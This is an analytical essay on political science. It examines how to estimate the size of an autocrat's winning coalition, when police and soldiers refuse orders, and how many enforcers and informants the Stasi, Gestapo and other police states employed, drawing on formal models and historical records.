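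They compared the new indicator with eight widely used measures of regime type to see which best accounted for 30 measures of what governments provide. They used Vuong tests, which compare how closely two models fit the same data, and the Akaike criterion, which rewards good fit but penalises a model for each additional quantity it estimates. The new indicator generally did better than the others, both across all countries and among democracies and non-democracies separately.

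The result for non-democracies matters most, because there the indicator can't succeed just by distinguishing dictatorships from democracies. It is good evidence that the indicator captures something that affects policy, though the researchers were testing their own theory. But the test compares the indicator only with other descriptions of regimes, not with a count of the people a leader needed. An indicator could do best in all 30 comparisons without showing whether a particular president depends on twenty people or twenty thousand.

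### Autocracies without rules

Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, doubt that better ratings would solve the problem for autocracies. Their later article *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the selectorate and the winning coalition mean much where no formal institution governs how one leader replaces another, or where such institutions make no difference. A club has rules about who may vote for its chair, but no rule determines whether a dictator needs a particular general's support, and the general himself may not know until a crisis. Hanson and Gallagher add that outsiders struggle to establish the sizes of the two groups even when they study a single country closely, so inferring them from general institutional ratings takes "a leap of faith".

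Hanson and Gallagher also argue that the theory's predictions fail in some important cases. The theory predicts that small coalitions produce repression, theft and poverty. This fits North Korea, where the ruling circle consists of family members, party elites and military officers. But Taiwan and South Korea industrialised rapidly under dictatorships whose coalitions were arguably no larger. China after 1978 and Vietnam after 1986 changed economic course dramatically, and Hanson and Gallagher find no link between these changes and any change in the measured size of the winning coalition or the selectorate.

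Their explanation is that leaders care about who is in the coalition as well as how many members it has. The model assumes that every member of the selectorate wants the same things, but in Taiwan and South Korea the ruling circle was allied with industrialists, who could profit from public goods such as education and infrastructure. The model also treats schools and free speech as a single kind of good, so it doesn't allow for a ruler who provides one and withholds the other, as the East Asian governments did.

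Four or five countries can't refute a claim about averages, and selectorate theorists could call them exceptions. Gallagher and Hanson reject this argument, citing other research that found both the best and the worst economic records among autocracies. In any case, what a government provides is a poor guide to the size of its coalition, so good schools and fast growth don't show that the ruler needs many backers.

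### Counting groups and their leaders

Bormann and colleagues tried to identify the people behind a government directly, using a dataset that records which ethnic groups hold power in each country. They define the selectorate (*S*) as the whole population except groups that face political discrimination, and the winning coalition (*W*) as the combined population share of the groups represented in the executive. If groups making up 10% of the population face discrimination and groups making up 35% are represented in the executive, *S* is 90% and *W* is 35%. The measure is continuous, and *W* can never exceed *S*. They tested it on studies of foreign aid and concluded that it was a valid alternative to the old index.

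This measure works only where ethnicity organises politics, as Bormann and colleagues acknowledge. It also vastly overstates the number of people whose loyalty a ruler needs. A minister from a group of five million may bring the president that group's support, but the president doesn't need five million people to each decide to stay loyal. If the minister could take the whole group into opposition, the number of loyal people the president needs from it may be closer to one.

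Another approach looks at the basis of a leader's power. Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) describe two such datasets in *Behind the Throne*. One tracks when a leader's source of support changes, using information such as whether the regime is military and which parties are in government. The other records the institution a dictator came from, such as the judiciary, the royal family or the Communist party. These datasets can suggest where to look for the backers a leader needs, but they don't show how many there are.

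Knutsen and colleagues built a larger dataset covering about 2,000 regimes in almost 200 countries from 1789 to 2020. About 1,000 country experts estimated the size and social make-up of the groups behind each regime. A *regime support group* is one that supports the regime and whose withdrawal would substantially raise the chance that the regime loses power. Of these definitions, this one is closest to the loyal coalition, because it depends on what would happen if people stopped cooperating. However, it concerns the regime, which can outlive any leader, and it includes groups as large as the urban middle class. Autocracies had smaller support coalitions than democracies on average, but their sizes varied widely, and differences in institutions explained only part of the variation. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that using institutions as a proxy for coalition size, as the older measures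 do, introduces considerable error.

They also report that support coalitions grew during the twentieth century, especially in autocracies. Modern dictators seem to rely on broader social groups than their predecessors, even without competitive elections. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that autocracy simply means a tiny *W*, unless we distinguish the mass support that makes a regime safer from the few people who could remove its leader.

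### When a few backers constrain a ruler more than many

In selectorate theory, a leader with more backers has to spend more to keep them loyal. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues by contrast that a dictator has more power over his own elites when he shares power with many actors, because he can play them off against each other, whereas a few could act together against him.

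A single member of the elite is usually weaker than the dictator, so members have to join forces to threaten him. This is harder when they belong to different institutions and social groups. They have fewer chances to meet away from the dictator's spies, so generals may not find out that party officials also want him gone. Even if they do, the two groups have to agree on who will govern afterwards. The weaker faction has good reason to fear that the stronger one will take everything, and may find it safer to stay with the dictator. Kaire quotes Miguel de la Madrid, a former president of Mexico, who recalled that his power "kept increasing" after the regime let in new political forces, because the old guard saw that he had other options.

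Having few backers isn't enough to constrain a ruler, because they also need resources of their own. Kaire expresses this as

collective action = power-sharing + cohesion × power-sharing,

where *power-sharing* means how far elites hold real positions in bodies such as legislatures and parties, and *cohesion* is higher when fewer distinct interests have a place in the regime. If power-sharing is zero, cohesion adds nothing. Kaire's example is North Korea, where one party holds nearly all the power that the leader doesn't, but the leader gives away very little. To take invented scores from 0 to 1, an elite with power-sharing of 0.8 and cohesion of 0.25 comes to 1.0, and so does an elite with power-sharing of 0.5 and full cohesion. The second group has much less power but can use it together.

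Kaire scored 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017, using indicators such as whether a party had held office for 20 years and whether the dictator had divided the military command. These scores are still ratings of institutions, and the form of the formula is an assumption. The argument also fits Knutsen and colleagues' finding that regimes with more varied support coalitions last longer, mainly because they face less danger from revolutions and civil wars. A varied coalition could help both a regime against outsiders and a dictator against his own insiders.

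Selectorate theory and Kaire can both be right, because selectorate theory explains what a backer must receive to turn down a rival's offer, while Kaire explains whether backers can organise a refusal. A ruler who replaces a thousand quarrelling backers with ten might pay less for loyalty overall but be easier to overthrow, if the ten trust each other and control something he can't take away. So an estimate of *W* should come with a note on who the coalition's members are, what they control, and whether they can talk freely.

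### Putting bounds on *W* for one country

An analyst studying one country can estimate the size of the winning coalition better by naming offices than by looking up a score. The result is a range. The low end is the smallest set of office-holders whose support would plausibly keep the leader in place, assuming that everyone else follows. The high end includes every office-holder whose group could seriously endanger the leader by withdrawing support, even if the leader wouldn't need all of them at once.

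Suppose another invented one-party state has 10 million party members and $10 billion in revenue. A majority of its 25-member politburo can dismiss the leader, and two commanders outside the politburo control the troops in the capital. The low estimate of *W* is 13 politburo members plus the 2 commanders, or 15 people. The high estimate is the 350-member central committee, which includes the politburo, plus 50 provincial leaders and 1,700 generals and senior security officials outside the committee, or 2,100 people. The analyst should report that *W* is between 15 and 2,100, and list the offices counted in each estimate.

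A range this wide is still useful because, in the selectorate model, the exact size of a very small coalition hardly affects what the leader spends on loyalty. With *d* at 0.9, the leader spends about 10% of revenue at both ends of the range. Each backer receives about $67 million a year if there are 15 of them and $476,000 if there are 2,100.

Evidence about the country can narrow the range. If the central committee has never overturned a politburo decision, its ordinary members probably belong only in the high estimate. If a previous leader fell when one garrison stayed in its barracks, that garrison's commander belongs even in the low estimate. The estimate should be dated, since a purge or a new appointment can change the coalition overnight.

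## Deciding which enforcers count: when police and soldiers refuse orders

The low estimate for the one-party state included two commanders because they control the troops in the capital, on the assumption that the troops would obey them. A payroll shows how many police and soldiers a state employs, but a ruler facing a crowd needs to know how many will leave their barracks when ordered and what they will do when they reach the crowd.

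### A guard can overthrow the ruler or just stand by

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. Police can break up ordinary protests, but they can rarely put down an uprising of tens of thousands, so dictators keep the army as a last resort. They are wary of using it because the resources and privileges that let soldiers crush the opposition also let them turn on the regime (The American Prospect, 2012). Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, like his predecessor, relied on internal security forces rather than the army for repression. He fled the country in January 2011 after mass protests.

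Some rulers deliberately share control of the military. According to *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023), an independent defence minister makes a ruler's promises easier to believe, because the minister can punish him for breaking them. But the minister could also stage a coup even if the ruler kept every promise. The paper cites Roessler's finding that coups are often much more likely than rebellions to remove a ruler, because the plotters can use the state's own weapons and money.

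Jack Paine has revised the dilemma by adding a second way for soldiers to be disloyal: they can refuse to fire on protesters and let them bring the ruler down. Unlike a coup, staying in barracks doesn't require secrecy, a plan or some idea of who will govern afterwards, so even an army too weak for a coup can do it. A ruler who underfunds his army to prevent a coup may therefore make refusal more likely. Professional soldiers can also expect the next government to need an army, while a dictator's personal guard has little hope of keeping its jobs.

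*Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (2014) models an autocrat who divides the country's wealth among himself, the military and the citizens. The military can either crush a revolt or stay passive. Under some conditions there are no coups, but the citizens revolt in every period and the military fights for the autocrat every time.

### What enforcers want in return

Soldiers who save a ruler have to trust him to pay them afterwards. Meng and colleagues summarise Roger Myerson's argument that once the danger has passed, the ruler no longer needs them and can break his promise, so soldiers who expect this don't fight. In Myerson's model, the ruler can solve the problem by letting his agents talk to each other in a court or parliament. If he cheats one of them, the rest find out and punish him together, so his promises become believable. The drawback is that officers can use the same meetings to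 discuss whether to obey.

How hard it is to secure obedience also depends on the order. *The Punisher's Dilemma* (De Mesquita, Myatt and colleagues, 2023) shows how threatening protesters with harsher punishment can backfire for a ruler who hopes to keep them at home and so need fewer obedient enforcers. In its theory, the government would rather concede than repress once enough people have joined a protest. Because harsh punishment harms the government as well as the protesters, a harsher threat can be less believable.

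Suppose avoiding concessions is worth 10,000 units to a government, and it loses 1 unit per protester if it clears a square with batons and 10 if it shoots. It will repress crowds of up to 10,000 people if it relies on batons, but only up to 1,000 if it relies on bullets, and it will give in to larger crowds. Two thousand protesters who understand this are safer facing bullets than batons, provided they all turn up.

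Harsher punishment can still work, because it also frightens people who aren't sure how many others will come. According to de Mesquita and colleagues, the outcome depends on how the government's costs rise as repression becomes harsher and more widespread, whether protesters gain personally by taking part, and whether people expect others to join. Part of the government's cost is probably what its enforcers demand. An officer who orders his men to shoot risks prosecution under the next government and the hatred of his neighbours, so he will usually want more for that than for ordering a baton charge.

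### A model of a ruler and his security service

A security service can also be quietly disloyal, taking the ruler's money but spending little of it on protecting him, and its weakness may not show until he needs it. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) model this in *Strength in Numbers?* with a ruler and a single agent who represents the army or the secret police.

In a simplified version, let *R* be the ruler's wealth, on a scale where 1 is the most he could have. He gives the service a budget *B*. The service spends *x* of it on security and keeps *B* − *x* for itself. The regime survives with probability *αx*, where *α* is the service's competence, from 0 to 1. If the regime falls, the service loses a fraction *γ* of what it kept. When *γ* is 1, the service depends entirely on the ruler. When *γ* is low, most of the money is safe, perhaps in a foreign bank. On average, the service ends up with

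(*B* − *x*)(1 − *γ* + *γαx*).

Each extra dollar spent on security leaves the service with less, but makes the rest more likely to survive. The best choice for the service is

*x* = *B*/2 − (1 − *γ*)/(2*αγ*),

or nothing at all if this is negative. Even a fully dependent service keeps half its budget, because it protects the ruler only in order to protect its own takings.

The ruler can't see what the service spends. He chooses *B* to maximise the wealth he has left multiplied by his chance of surviving to enjoy it, which is (*R* − *B*)*αx*. This gives

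*B* = *R*/2 + (1 − *γ*)/(2*αγ*),

and a chance of survival of *αR*/4 − (1 − *γ*)/(4*γ*).

The table shows the results as percentages of the ruler's wealth, with *R* and *α* both at 1. They are illustrations, not estimates.

| Dependence on the ruler (*γ*) | Budget | Spent on security | Kept by the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 43.8% |
| 0.6 | 83.3% | 8.3% | 75.0% |

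Dragu and Gieczewski's main result is that as the service becomes less dependent on the ruler, he gives it more money and gets less security for it. He pays more because a small budget would give such a service no reason to protect him. In this example, the regime's chance of survival equals the share spent on security, so it falls from 25% to about 8%. Only the direction of the change is informative, because these formulas limit any regime's chance of survival to at most 25%.

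The result is a reason to distrust security budgets and headcounts as measures of strength. As a country gets richer, its security budget and its real strength should grow together. But a budget that is unusually large for the country's wealth may be compensating for a corrupt or incompetent service. Dragu and Gieczewski suggest lowering the estimated strength of such a country, unless it has dangerous neighbours or, like the United States, worldwide military aims.

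Corruption may even harm a ruler more than the political ambition at the center of the guardianship dilemma. An earlier formal model, Dragu and Przeworski's *Preventive Repression* (2018), compares the two. Its security agents can gain either by using political influence to take a share of the ruler's spoils or by corruption that leaves those spoils untouched. The ruler is more likely to survive when political influence is their only option, because agents who depend on his spoils have more reason to defend his power than agents who can get rich elsewhere.

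### Loyal or competent

A ruler choosing a security chief might accept less competence in return for more dependence. In the simplified model, a brilliant general with *α* at 1 and *γ* at 0.6 gives the ruler an 8.3% chance of survival. A former bodyguard who is only 60% as competent but would lose everything with the ruler gives him a 15% chance and costs less. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) reports that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

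Egorov and Sonin explain why a competent subordinate can be dangerous to a dictator. In their model, the dictator doesn't know whether she is vulnerable and appoints a subordinate to find out. If he privately prefers the opposition, he can tell her that she is safe when he thinks she is in danger. She takes no precautions and falls if he is right, but if he is wrong, she survives and can punish him for lying. A more competent subordinate is more likely to be right, so he risks less by lying.

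Suppose that the dictator is vulnerable one time in five. If a subordinate who judges the situation correctly 90% of the time concludes that the dictator is vulnerable, there is a 69% chance that he is right. For a subordinate who judges correctly only 60% of the time, the chance is just 27%, so a betrayal would probably fail and he stays loyal. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a subordinate with poor judgment can be loyal without liking the dictator.

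Repression worsens the trade-off between loyalty and competence over time. A dictator with a record of repression is more likely to be executed if she falls, so she cares more about loyalty and appoints less able people, who then give her bad advice. Egorov and Sonin list several empirical studies that found this trade-off in different settings. Rulers can sometimes escape it, though. In a rival model that Egorov and Sonin mention, the ruler appoints the most competent general and keeps him in check by underfunding him. Francisco Franco also brought in able economic reformers in 1957–59, about two decades into his rule in Spain, after a sharp fall in repression.

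Similar drawbacks appear among ordinary soldiers. *Fighting for Tyranny* used more than 100 million Red Army personnel records from the Second World War and found that soldiers from places more heavily repressed under Stalin before the war were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but received fewer decorations for bravery. *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* examined armies that used violence against their own troops, drawing on Soviet records and data on 526 land battles in 75 conflicts between 1939 and 2011. The violence kept some soldiers from fleeing, but casualties rose and the troops showed less initiative. So fear can make soldiers obey, at least on a battlefield. It may work less well against a crowd in a city square, where a soldier can stand in line as ordered and then aim over people's heads.

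### East Germany, October 1989

In the 1980s the Stasi grew into the largest secret police in the world relative to population. On 8 October 1989, as protests spread, East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, and his minister for state security, Erich Mielke, ordered it to carry out "Plan X", which called for a state of emergency and for the Stasi to arrest a large number of people and hold them indefinitely. Mielke told the local offices to begin the arrests, but they ignored him. Dragu and Gieczewski tell this story in a footnote that relies on a single history of the Stasi, by J. O. Koehler, so the details deserve some caution.

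The local offices did nothing, rather than arrest Mielke or join the protesters. Paine added this kind of disloyalty to the guardianship dilemma. Dragu and Gieczewski attribute the Stasi's failure to corruption and other problems of control. Corruption could explain poor equipment and low morale, but it's a less obvious reason for ignoring a direct order. Stasi officers also had unusually strong reasons to want the regime to survive, since no successor was likely to employ them.

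The refusal fits the model if officers no longer believed that repression would work. By the formula for *x*, a service with *γ* at 0.9 and a budget of half the ruler's greatest possible wealth stops spending anything on security once *α* falls below about 0.22. An officer who thinks the regime will fall whatever he does gains nothing by arresting his neighbours, and he might have to answer for it later. Each office would also have had reason to consider what the others would do, because it would bear all the blame if it made arrests alone and was unlikely to be punished if it joined a general refusal. The refusal may therefore have been partly a symptom of the regime's weakness. Honecker lost office ten days after the order, but mass emigration and Moscow's unwillingness to intervene were also pushing the regime towards collapse.

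### Why refusals are hard to count

It is hard to measure how often security forces defect and how much it matters. If units desert mainly when a regime is already failing, defection will seem to contribute more to the regime's collapse than it does. Most of the quantitative research also concerns uprisings that threatened to bring down the regime, and it concentrates on armies, although police and secret police do most of the everyday repression.

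Rulers avoid giving orders they expect their forces to refuse. Suppose that in 100 crises, 40 rulers correctly expect a refusal and give no order, while the other 60 order a crackdown and 12 of them are refused. The recorded refusal rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%, but the forces were unwilling in 52 of the 100 crises.

But a government that doesn't repress may have had obedient forces all along. In *The Authoritarian Wager*, Slantchev and Matush (2016) point to regimes whose repression suddenly collapsed although their security forces were well funded and reliable. They explain this by the ruler's decision to allow open opposition and risk losing power. So before treating a past crisis as evidence of refusal, an analyst should establish that someone gave an order and that a unit received it. The East German case is valuable because, if Koehler is right, it meets both conditions.

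### A rule for the count

Enforcers count as part of the loyal coalition to the extent that other units couldn't replace them in time if their unit refused orders. For a task the ruler can't survive without, such as holding the capital for two days, the number of a unit's members who count is the number of enforcers the task requires minus the number other units could supply in time. If the result is negative, none of the unit's members count, and if it exceeds the size of the unit, all of them do.

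The rule can give a badly wrong answer when the analyst applies it to one regiment at a time. Suppose a task takes 3,000 soldiers and the ruler has two regiments of 3,000. Neither regiment seems to count, because the other could replace it, but the ruler falls if both refuse. The analyst should therefore treat everyone who is likely to refuse at the same time, for the same reason, as a single unit.

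Different forces may also be poor substitutes for each other. *Civil dissent and repression* (2021) used monthly data from African countries and found that police and auxiliary groups such as militias complement each other. Regimes often use the better-regulated police against violent riots, when they worry most about controlling their own agents. A militia of 5,000 may therefore replace far fewer than 5,000 police officers.

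The table applies the rule to three invented forces.

| Force | Needed | Others could supply in time | Members who count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palace guard of 1,200 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Police force of 40,000, unrest in one province | 1,500 | 1,900 | 0 |
| The same police force, unrest in all 20 provinces | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Conscript army of 100,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The palace guard works in three shifts of 400, and each shift needs 300 people to hold the building. An attack might come at any hour, and no other unit could arrive within minutes, so the ruler needs 300 loyal guards in every shift. The blocking group is much smaller, because 101 refusals in the shift on duty would leave too few guards to hold the building.

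The police force has 2,000 officers in each of 20 provinces, and holding a province takes 1,500. If the police in one province refuse orders, each of the other 19 can send 100 officers the next day, so the ruler can do without the officers who refused. If there is unrest everywhere, no province can spare anyone, and the ruler needs three-quarters of the force to be loyal. The required coalition can therefore grow from nothing to 30,000 in a week because protests have spread, without any change in the payroll.

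The same test applies to officials without weapons. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) describes the moral dilemma of bureaucrats whose superiors order them to ban protests, approve political dismissals or withhold social payments. If one clerk refuses, a colleague can usually sign the form instead, and the work rarely has to be done within hours. Few clerks would therefore count individually, though a whole ministry might.

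The example counts the army as one unit because conscripts come from the same families and towns as the protesters. Professional troops can supply 15,000 of the 20,000 soldiers needed in the capital, so the ruler needs 5,000 conscripts. Any 5,000 who are willing will be enough, and he can pick regiments from distant regions whose soldiers have no relatives in the crowd. But if some of the other conscripts took their rifles and joined the protesters, he would need more than 20,000 soldiers to hold the capital and would have fewer to choose from.

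## Counting enforcers and informants in past police states

An estimate of how many enforcers a ruler needs can start with the number that past rulers employed. The Stasi is the usual benchmark, partly because it was so large and partly because enough of its files survived for historians to count its people. When East Germany collapsed in 1989, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff and about 173,000 informants, according to the historian Gary Bruce in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (Spiekermann, 2014).

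The *enforcement ratio* is the number of inhabitants per enforcer, or per enforcer or informant, so a lower ratio means denser policing. East Germany had about 16.4 million inhabitants, or one Stasi employee for every 180 people and one employee or informant for every 62. Writers who use the previous year's slightly larger population get 63.

These numbers are fairly good counts of the names on a payroll and in a card index, but a much poorer guide to how many people it took to control East Germans.

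### What the Stasi's staff did

About 13,000 of the 91,015 were soldiers, most of them in a regiment that guarded government buildings. The ministry also checked passports at the border, intercepted radio signals, held prisoners and spied on West Germany. The historian Gieseke notes in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit* that its strict loyalty standards applied to everyone, from the kitchen help to the minister, so the payroll shows how many people the regime had vetted but not how many of them did surveillance.

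Bruce studied two Stasi district offices. In Perleberg, 24 of the 53 employees worked directly on surveillance in 1989, and in Gransee 17 of 35 did. The others were mostly clerks and building guards. According to Gieseke's chapter in the same collection, the Stasi had more than 200 local offices, with nearly 50 staff each on average by 1989. That makes roughly 10,000 people, about a ninth of the total staff, but they ran more than half of all informants.

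Perleberg had roughly 90,000 inhabitants, so each of its surveillance officers covered about 3,750 people. Regional and central departments also worked there, so the real coverage was denser. Still, officers who knew the district and dealt with its informants were far scarcer than the national figure of one per 180 people suggests.

The Stasi was also large partly because it had to stop people from leaving East Germany, a task that many dictatorships don't have. From 1961 on, 70 to 80% of its arrest cases involved people who had tried to leave. A regime that lets discontented citizens emigrate needs fewer officers.

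### Where the popular ratios come from

Writers often compare the Stasi with Nazi Germany's Gestapo and the Soviet KGB. A history magazine article by Hitchcock gives the four usual figures, three of which are misleading: one Gestapo agent for every 2,000 people, one KGB agent for every 5,830, and one Stasi officer or informant for every 63, or every 6.5 by more extreme estimates.

The usual figure of one KGB agent per 5,830 people looks like an arithmetical slip. The Kirkus Reviews review of *Stasi*, John Koehler's 1999 history, gives 480,000 full-time agents for 280 million people, which is one per 583. But the KGB's staff included some 200,000 border troops, whereas East Germany's border troops belonged to the army. Without its border troops, the KGB had about one employee for every 1,000 people.

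The popular Gestapo figure of one staff member per 2,000 people, by contrast, seems too high for the years before the war. Bruce puts the Gestapo's prewar staff at only 7,000 in a country of roughly 67 million, or about one per 9,600. One per 2,000 would have required more than 33,000 staff. The Gestapo grew a great deal during the war, and the popular figure probably describes those years. Anyone who uses it should say so, because a force hunting resistance movements and foreign forced labourers has a different job from one policing a country at peace.

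Koehler's estimate of one informer per 6.5 people counts part-time informers as well as regular ones. In a population of 16.4 million, it implies about 2.5 million informers at one time. The Stasi-Mediathek, the online collection of the Stasi's records archive, puts the total number of informants between 1950 and 1989 at about 620,000. Koehler's figure is four times the number the Stasi formally had over those four decades. It could be true only if it includes everyone who ever passed on a remark to an official, and nobody has counted those people.

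The Stasi figure of one per 62 or 63 survives this check, but it depends on who counts as an informant.

### The dispute over the informants

In 2013 the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued in his book *Stasi konkret* that the Stasi had 109,000 informants at the end, not the 189,000 that the federal agency in charge of its files had been reporting. He worked for that agency, and the disagreement reached parliament. The government's answer, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (2013), shows how the two totals fit together:

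- The Stasi's own statistics for the end of 1988 list 109,281 informants.
- They leave out about 30,000 people who provided flats, addresses or telephones for secret meetings.
- They also leave out about 33,000 "societal collaborators", who were known supporters of the regime and reported in more general terms.
- The agency added about 15,000 informants of the foreign intelligence branch, though the 109,281 may already include them.

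The first three items add up to about 172,000, nearly the 173,000 in Bruce's chapter. All four come to about 187,000, and a few smaller categories account for the rest. So both sides accepted much the same records but disagreed about whether someone who lent the secret police a spare room was an informant. German courts count such people because they have to decide whether a person knowingly helped the Stasi. An analyst who wants to know how many people were watching their neighbours might reasonably leave them out.

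The agency (BStU) then checked samples of the disputed files and reported the results in *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). Researchers looked up 872 files on secret meeting places and could use 502 of them. In 245 of the usable files (49%), there was no civilian helper, because Stasi staff had rented the place themselves under a cover story or borrowed it from another institution. Of the 257 real helpers, 71 had also delivered reports, and 33 of those had given information about particular people.

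The sample does not show that half of the 30,000 never existed. The Stasi had begun in 1983 to register flats without a helper separately, and the researchers found only four errors in a test of 182 index cards. They suspect that in the autumn of 1989 officers destroyed the files of real helpers first, which would leave too many empty files in the sample.

The researchers read all 144 surviving files on societal collaborators from one district, Nordhausen. Thirteen files contained no reports, and 51 people had reported only on matters connected with their jobs. Another 43 had also reported on people or events in their free time. Only about a third had signed a commitment to work for the Stasi. Much of this contact hardly differed from the official dealings a deputy factory manager or a policeman would have had with the ministry anyway.

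The agency kept both categories in the total because each included many real collaborators and nobody could precisely subtract the rest. Its most important finding was that the statistics for every category count files, and many informants' files lay untouched for long periods. Nobody knows how many of the 109,281 were active, so even Kowalczuk's lower number probably overstates how many people were informing at any one time.

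### Turnover, and what an informant was worth

If about 620,000 people were informants over 40 years, the Stasi had to recruit about 15,500 a year on average. We can turn this into a rough length of service:

average stay = average number of informants × years ÷ number who ever served.

If the Stasi had 120,000 informants in an average year, an invented but plausible figure, each stayed for just under eight years on average. Because of this turnover, comparing East Germany's total of 620,000 with another country's informants in a single year exaggerates the Stasi's density more than threefold.

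The average doesn't show a large change over time. Gieseke's *Different Shades of Gray* (2010) describes how, in the early years, the secret police of the Soviet bloc hurriedly recruited tens of thousands of people, mostly under heavy pressure, and these recruits got out at the first opportunity. In East Germany they often fled to the West. After an uprising in June 1953, the Stasi doubled its number of informants within two years, and Gieseke thinks many of the new ones were nearly useless.

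Stasi guidelines warned repeatedly against coercion, and Erich Mielke, the minister, wrote in 1958 that coerced recruits had damaged the organisation. Officers still collected compromising material, because their promotions and bonuses depended on how many informants they ran and how often they met them. One informant in the two districts that Bruce studied asked to stop because spying conflicted with his Christian faith. His officer asked him whether he liked his teaching job, and he kept informing. People who refused at the outset usually suffered no consequences, and telling a friend about the approach was often enough to end it, but few East Germans could have known that.

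Recruiters also approached people who already supported the regime, because it was easier. About half of all informants were members of the ruling party, compared with one in five adults. The leadership disliked this because people knew which of their neighbours were party members and were careful what they said to them.

The number of officers who could listen, read and write reports limited how much the Stasi learned, however many informants it registered. Its Perleberg office had about 624 informants in 1988, or 26 for each surveillance officer. The office held 2,168 meetings with informants that year, so the average informant met an officer three or four times. Meeting every informant monthly would have required more than three times as many meetings.

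The Stasi could easily spare any single informant, but losing one officer in Perleberg would have cut off 26 of them. Between 1968 and 1982, 47% of Stasi staff had a relative in the organisation. These family ties probably made each of them more loyal, but they also made relatives more likely to refuse orders together.

### How the Gestapo managed with so few

The usual explanation for the Gestapo's small size is that the public did much of its work. The historian Robert Gellately showed from its files that many Germans reported others without being asked, so officers could wait for information to arrive. The figure of 7,000 excludes these informants, as well as the ordinary police, the criminal police and a Nazi party with officials in every neighbourhood, all of which the Gestapo could call on.

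On this account, the Stasi needed its huge network because East Germans volunteered less information, and historians have often treated the difference as a measure of how popular the two regimes were. Gieseke calls the contrast empirically shaky, and Bruce's evidence supports him. In 1955, when the Stasi had just doubled its number of informants, between 30 and 50% of its major operations against suspected opponents began with an anonymous tip. In Perleberg in the 1980s, at least 40% of surveillance operations began with mail inspection or with "contact persons". These were head teachers, factory managers, landlords and hospital directors who passed information to an officer but were never registered as informants. Some officers thought them more useful than regular informants.

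The Gestapo sought out its targets more actively than the usual account implies, at least when they belonged to groups such as Catholics. The great majority of people in both dictatorships never denounced anyone.

Tips take less work than informants because nobody has to recruit or visit the person who sends them, but officers still have to check them, and many are worthless. Police who rely on denunciations sometimes end up pursuing private grudges. A 70-year-old man told the Stasi that his cleaning lady was a Western spy, and it investigated for a year before it found that she had rejected his advances. In Gransee, a policeman's vague suspicion that a horse-breeding society was a front for former Nazis led to another formal investigation that came to nothing.

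The Gestapo could control Germany with only 7,000 people because other institutions cooperated and enough of the public kept sending tips. If either had stopped, the regime would have had to hire its own watchers, as the Stasi did, or make do with much less information.

### Other police states, occupiers and colonial rulers

Gieseke compares the informant networks of several communist states, and *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl 2024) cites estimates for Romania and Stalin's Soviet Union. The ratios in the table are round population figures divided by these counts.

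| Country and date | Informants | Inhabitants per informant |
|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1989 | 450,000 | 50 |
| East Germany, 1989 | 173,000 | 95 |
| Soviet Union, 1934 | 500,000 | 320 |
| Poland, 1980s | 70,000 | 530 |
| Hungary, 1980s | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| Soviet Union, 1967 | 166,000 | 1,400 |

The Romanian figure would make the Stasi's network only the second densest, although Gieseke considers East Germany's expansion unique even in the Soviet bloc. Dormant files may well explain the discrepancy, and they account for part of the East German total too, so the table does not establish which network was densest.

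The lower rows make it hard to argue that a communist state needed one informant for every hundred people. Hungary had less than a tenth of East Germany's informant density, and its communist government lasted until the same year. The KGB cut its informants by two thirds after Stalin's death, and the Soviet state lasted almost four more decades. Hungary's rulers could rely on Soviet troops, which had put down the revolution of 1956, but so could East Germany's.

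Many countries employ about two to four police officers per 1,000 people. The Stasi's 5.5 staff per 1,000 were in addition to East Germany's regular police.

Armies that occupy hostile territory need far more. American counterinsurgency doctrine in 2006 recommended 20 to 25 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. That is one for every 40 to 50 people, or 40,000 to 50,000 for a city of two million. This was a rule of thumb from a mixed set of past campaigns, so control doesn't suddenly become possible at that ratio. But it suggests how many people a ruler needs when few locals cooperate and some fight back.

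British India lies at the other extreme. The Indian Civil Service, which administered it, had only about a thousand members for some 300 million people in the early twentieth century. They ruled through several hundred thousand Indian soldiers, police and clerks, and through princes, landowners and village headmen who collected taxes and kept order. An official in a district of a million people could give orders because these intermediaries passed them on, much as La Boétie's tyrant relied on his six favourites. When an empire looks thinly staffed, it is usually because analysts have counted only the people at the top.

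### What the numbers achieved

Choulis and colleagues ran what they describe as the first cross-national test of whether secret police reduce protest. They looked for forces that target political opponents, answer directly to the leader, keep their members and operations secret, specialise in domestic surveillance, and use violent methods such as torture and indefinite detention. They then compared protest in 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010, using a single scale built from eight existing protest datasets.

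Countries had less protest in years when they had secret police. The drop was larger than the one in Poland or Estonia on independence, when large movements had just got what they wanted. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, and conditions such as income and population. The result also held when they controlled for how far a ruler had split up his security forces or brought them under his personal control. They suggest that secret police prevent protest by finding and arresting organisers and by making others afraid to join.

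This study has a serious limitation for estimating how many enforcers a ruler needs, because it records only whether a secret police force exists. A force of 500 counts the same as one of 91,015. The estimate was also less precise in comparisons of years within a single regime. Many of the changes in the data happen when a new regime abolishes its predecessor's secret police, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the police from everything else that changes at the same time. The finding is decent evidence that having a secret police helps a dictator, but it doesn't show how the benefit changes with the size of the force.

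However, Choulis and colleagues cite a study that found communities in communist Poland with more exposure to secret police officers were more likely to protest, and another that found political imprisonment in East Germany led to more protest. Surveillance can anger people as well as frighten them, and which effect is stronger may depend on how visible the surveillance is.

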